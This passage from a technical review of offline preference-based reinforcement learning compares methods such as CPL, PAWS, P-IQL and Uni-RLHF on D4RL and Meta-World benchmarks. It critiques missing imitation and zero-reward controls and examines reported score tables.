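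The same paper's preference experiments show that a high score can be misleading. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100. On HalfCheetah-medium, agents trained on preference labels scored 103, but agents given zero reward scored 95. On Maze2D-medium, agents trained on just 15 labels scored 86 and agents given zero reward scored −11, so only the maze result shows that the agents learned much from the labels.

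### Why a wrong reward can work

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents on random rewards and on the true reward with its sign reversed. They tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks, with ten seeds each. On Hopper, some agents trained on the reversed reward still learned to hop forward, and in a few cases did better than agents trained on the true reward.

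Their explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they avoid actions whose consequences the data don't show, because no new experience can correct an over-optimistic estimate. The agent therefore tends to stay where it has data. In many Hopper and Walker2d datasets, recordings stop when the robot falls, so the agent can stay within the data for long only if it keeps moving without falling. With expert data, it can do so only by acting like the expert.

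The effect was weaker where agents could stay within the data in many different ways. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true reward. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

A preference-learning experiment on a fixed dataset needs two controls. The first is behaviour cloning, which measures the return from imitating the data. The second is the same offline algorithm trained with zero reward, which shows how much pessimism adds. This effect can be substantial, since Li and colleagues found that agents trained with wrong rewards often beat behaviour cloning. If a preference-trained agent beats only behaviour cloning, its advantage may come from the offline algorithm rather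 than the preference labels.

### Fitting a reward model or training the policy directly

In the older two-stage design, the program first fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the labelled pairs. It then uses the model to assign a reward to every recorded step and runs an ordinary offline algorithm. A common choice is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of good recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones, then imitates the recorded actions in proportion to their estimated advantage. The combination is called P-IQL. Preference Transformer replaces the reward model with one that can take earlier steps into account and weight some moments more than others. SARA's similarity score also serves as a reward for a later offline stage.

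The alternative is to train the policy on the preferences directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the idea that people judge regret, so the probability of preferring a segment depends on the sum of its optimal advantages. If the agent is also rewarded for randomness, as in SAC, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

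where $\alpha$ sets the value of randomness. Substituting this into the preference formula removes the reward and leaves only the policy:

$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment, $\sigma^-$ is the rejected one and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and there is no discounting. If the log-probabilities of the actions sum to −30 in the preferred segment and −50 in the rejected one, the predicted probability of this preference is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Training raises the probability of actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones, and it uses no reward model or critic.

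With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that give high probability to actions not in the data. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a number below 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.97. If the policy makes all the recorded actions more likely, so that the sums become −20 and −40, the loss falls to 0.69. Without the multiplier, the loss would be 0.13 in both cases, so it would not push the policy to stay close to the data.

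Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks with simulated regret-based labels and four seeds. With one label for every two segments, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. It learned from images in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters. They also used human labels on D4RL data, with 100 labels for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset.

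| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

CPL's best results are on the medium-expert datasets, where longer recordings tend to be better and an agent can do well without a good reward. The medium-replay datasets are a harder test of the labels, and CPL trails Preference Transformer by 28 points on the Walker2d one. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labeller followed fixed rules that don't match the regret model. The comparison has no imitation or zero-reward control.

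DPPO, also from 2023, trains the policy directly too, but first fits a model that predicts which of two whole segments a person would prefer. It uses that model to label many more pairs from unlabelled recordings. Taranovic and colleagues ran DPPO without the unlabelled recordings. With 500 labels, it succeeded 9% of the time on Sweep Into and 1% on Peg Insert Side, far below imitation. This test measures how much DPPO depends on those recordings, but doesn't show how well it works with them.

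### PAWS with 50 and 500 labels

Although labels apply to whole segments, an ordinary offline algorithm queries the reward model one step at a time. PAWS, the 2026 method by Taranovic and colleagues, avoids that query by giving every action in a segment the same weight:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{\sigma} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\lambda}\right)\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$A(\sigma)$ is the learned advantage of the whole segment. A very large $\lambda$ makes all the weights equal, which turns PAWS into behaviour cloning, so behaviour cloning is a natural comparison. On Meta-World, the program sets $\lambda$ so that the weights are as concentrated as they would be if a tenth of the segments had equal weight and the rest had none.

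Taranovic and colleagues recorded equal amounts of behaviour from four policies of different quality on each of ten Meta-World tasks. They used the best policy to generate the simulated labels. They ran ten seeds per condition, smoothed each run's evaluations and reported the peak, which biases all the scores upwards. The table averages the success rates over the ten tasks. The error bars are two standard errors, calculated by combining the published error bars for the individual tasks.

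| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 ± 1.9% | 57.3 ± 1.2% |
| CPL | 42.9 ± 2.3% | 67.6 ± 1.5% |
| P-IQL | 48.9 ± 2.0% | 70.7 ± 1.3% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 ± 1.1% | 73.5 ± 0.6% |
| PAWS, Transformer | 51.6 ± 2.3% | 78.2 ± 1.1% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 ± 3.0% | 78.3 ± 1.0% |

With 50 labels, PAWS scores about 5 points higher than imitation but is not distinguishable from Preference Transformer. With 500 labels, it scores almost 5 points higher than Preference Transformer, a difference well outside the error bars.

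Increasing the number of labels from 50 to 500 improved PAWS with the simple network by more than the uncertainty on nine of the ten tasks. On the tenth, Button Press, success stayed at 82%. Only part of the gain comes from knowing which segments are better. Behaviour cloning also improved by 11 points, presumably because ten times as many pairs contain more behaviour to copy. After subtracting that improvement, PAWS still gains 16 ± 4 points and the other three preference methods gain 11 to 14, all well above their error bars. On Sweep Into, PAWS gained 38 points and behaviour cloning 28, a difference that could be due to chance.

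These budgets are far smaller than the thousands of labels that PEBBLE used on Meta-World. However, online agents also have to discover good behaviour by exploring, while a quarter of the data here came from a policy that nearly always succeeded.

The locomotion tests used fixed episodes of 250 steps, so the quality of a recording couldn't be inferred from its length. The table gives average returns and two standard errors over ten seeds. The PAWS results are for the simple network.

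| Task | Imitation, 50 | Imitation, 500 | P-IQL, 50 | P-IQL, 500 | PAWS, 50 | PAWS, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 546 ± 43 | 593 ± 34 | 567 ± 37 | 847 ± 12 | 707 ± 26 | 882 ± 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,019 ± 29 | 1,085 ± 66 | 1,029 ± 20 | 1,031 ± 107 | 810 ± 93 | 1,450 ± 251 |
| Hopper | 456 ± 45 | 401 ± 22 | 397 ± 39 | 571 ± 65 | 512 ± 57 | 637 ± 50 |
| Walker2d | 167 ± 33 | 266 ± 30 | 116 ± 33 | 947 ± 32 | 235 ± 70 | 1,023 ± 16 |

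The extra labels improved PAWS by more than the uncertainty on all four tasks. On Walker2d, it came close to the best recorded policy, which averaged 1,093, while imitation reached only 266, which is strong evidence that PAWS learned from preferences. The results with 50 labels are mixed. Taranovic and colleagues state that both versions of PAWS beat every baseline at both budgets, but on HalfCheetah this version scored 209 points below imitation.

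Much of the method's advantage comes from weighting whole segments. When Taranovic and colleagues weighted single steps instead, average success on Meta-World with 500 labels fell from 78% to 67% with the simple network and to 63% with the Transformer. However, each segment came from one policy, so its quality was fairly even. The researchers acknowledge that segments mixing good and bad actions would favour weighting single steps.

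Ten people also each labelled 50 pairs per task on two tasks. Each of the ten runs used a different person's labels, so the error bars include differences between people. With these labels, PAWS with the simple network succeeded 56% of the time on Button Press and 86% on Door Open, compared with 82% and 65% with simulated labels. Imitation's success rate moved in the same directions, from 69% to 45% and from 48% to 74%, so the recordings probably differed, and PAWS's lead over imitation is a fairer way to compare the labels. On Button Press, that lead was 13 points with simulated labels and 12 with human ones. On Door Open it was 17 and 12, and the uncertainty is too large to tell these apart.

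### Learning from unlabelled behaviour first

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* makes more use of recordings that have no labels. Before it sees any preferences, the program learns two networks from the recorded behaviour. The backward network $B$ turns each state into a list of numbers. The forward network $F$ predicts which states the agent will visit after an action if it then follows a given policy. Together they estimate the expected discounted number of visits to a later state $s'$:

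$$M(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

The vector $z$ specifies a task, and the program trains one policy to perform the task for any $z$. If the rewards were known, $z$ would be the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the data. With preferences, the program searches for a $z$ that points towards the average $B$ of preferred segments and away from that of rejected ones. While the networks stay fixed, only the few hundred numbers in $z$ have to be learned from the labels, and the search has no local optima. The full method then fine-tunes the networks.

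The paper mainly uses the Control Suite instead of D4RL to avoid datasets on which agents trained with wrong rewards still score well. The Control Suite data come from agents that explored for novelty, so copying them should not solve the tasks. With 2,000 simulated labels and five seeds, the full method had the highest mean on 15 of 16 tasks. On Walker-walk it averaged 962 ± 4, compared with 714 ± 139 without fine-tuning and 220 ± 4 for the best of five other offline preference methods. On the remaining task, moving a point to the bottom right corner, it scored 6 out of 1,000 because the data and the labelled segments rarely covered that region.

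Extra labels matter less when this much has been learned beforehand. On four Quadruped tasks, cutting the budget from 2,000 labels to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%, or roughly 80 points. The standard deviation on each task was at most 32 points with 2,000 labels, so the drop is probably real unless runs with 200 labels varied much more.

With human labels, the method did not consistently lead. It scored 70 ± 10 to DPPO's 76 ± 14 on one dataset of a robotic hand twirling a pen, and 89 ± 10 to DPPO's 75 ± 8 on another.

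### Crowd labels and simulated labels

Uni-RLHF provides the broadest offline comparison of human and simulated labels. Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips. Each person saw a description of the task and five examples labelled by the researchers. The researchers discarded labels from people who did badly on checked pairs. In a test on a driving task, these steps raised agreement with expert labels to 98%. For Walker2d, the researchers told people to put a normal gait first and distance second, so the labels partly reflect the researchers' standard.

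The table shows average D4RL scores over nine Gym datasets, with three seeds each. CQL and TD3+BC are two other offline algorithms.

| Algorithm and reward network | True reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| IQL, Transformer | 82 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL, simple network | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| CQL, Transformer | 78 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3+BC, simple network | 76 | 75 | 52 |
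| TD3+BC, Transformer | 76 | 63 | 72 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with simulated ones. The data support this for IQL with the simple reward network, where the 95% interval for the difference is about −4 to 3 points. For TD3+BC, crowd labels were 23 ± 13 points worse with the simple reward network and 8 ± 7 points better with the Transformer.

A single failed run can also create a gap. On expert data for hammering a nail, IQL with the simple network scored 127.4 ± 0.2 with simulated labels and 91.2 ± 62.3 with crowd labels. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would produce that mean and spread.

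Some of the agreement between human and simulated labels may come from the datasets. On Walker2d-medium-expert, IQL scored between 109 and 112 with every kind of label and with the true reward, but without a zero-reward control, it is unclear how much the labels contributed. Results differed more on Hopper-medium-replay, which is harder. With the simple network, IQL scored 87 ± 6 using crowd labels and 70 ± 14 using simulated labels. With the Transformer, it scored 23 ± 1 using the same crowd labels and 64 ± 22 using the simulated ones.

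The comparison with the true reward also needs some caution, because its three Walker2d scores are identical for IQL and TD3+BC to the second decimal of both mean and standard deviation. Two different algorithms would not match this closely by chance, so at least one set is probably a copying error.
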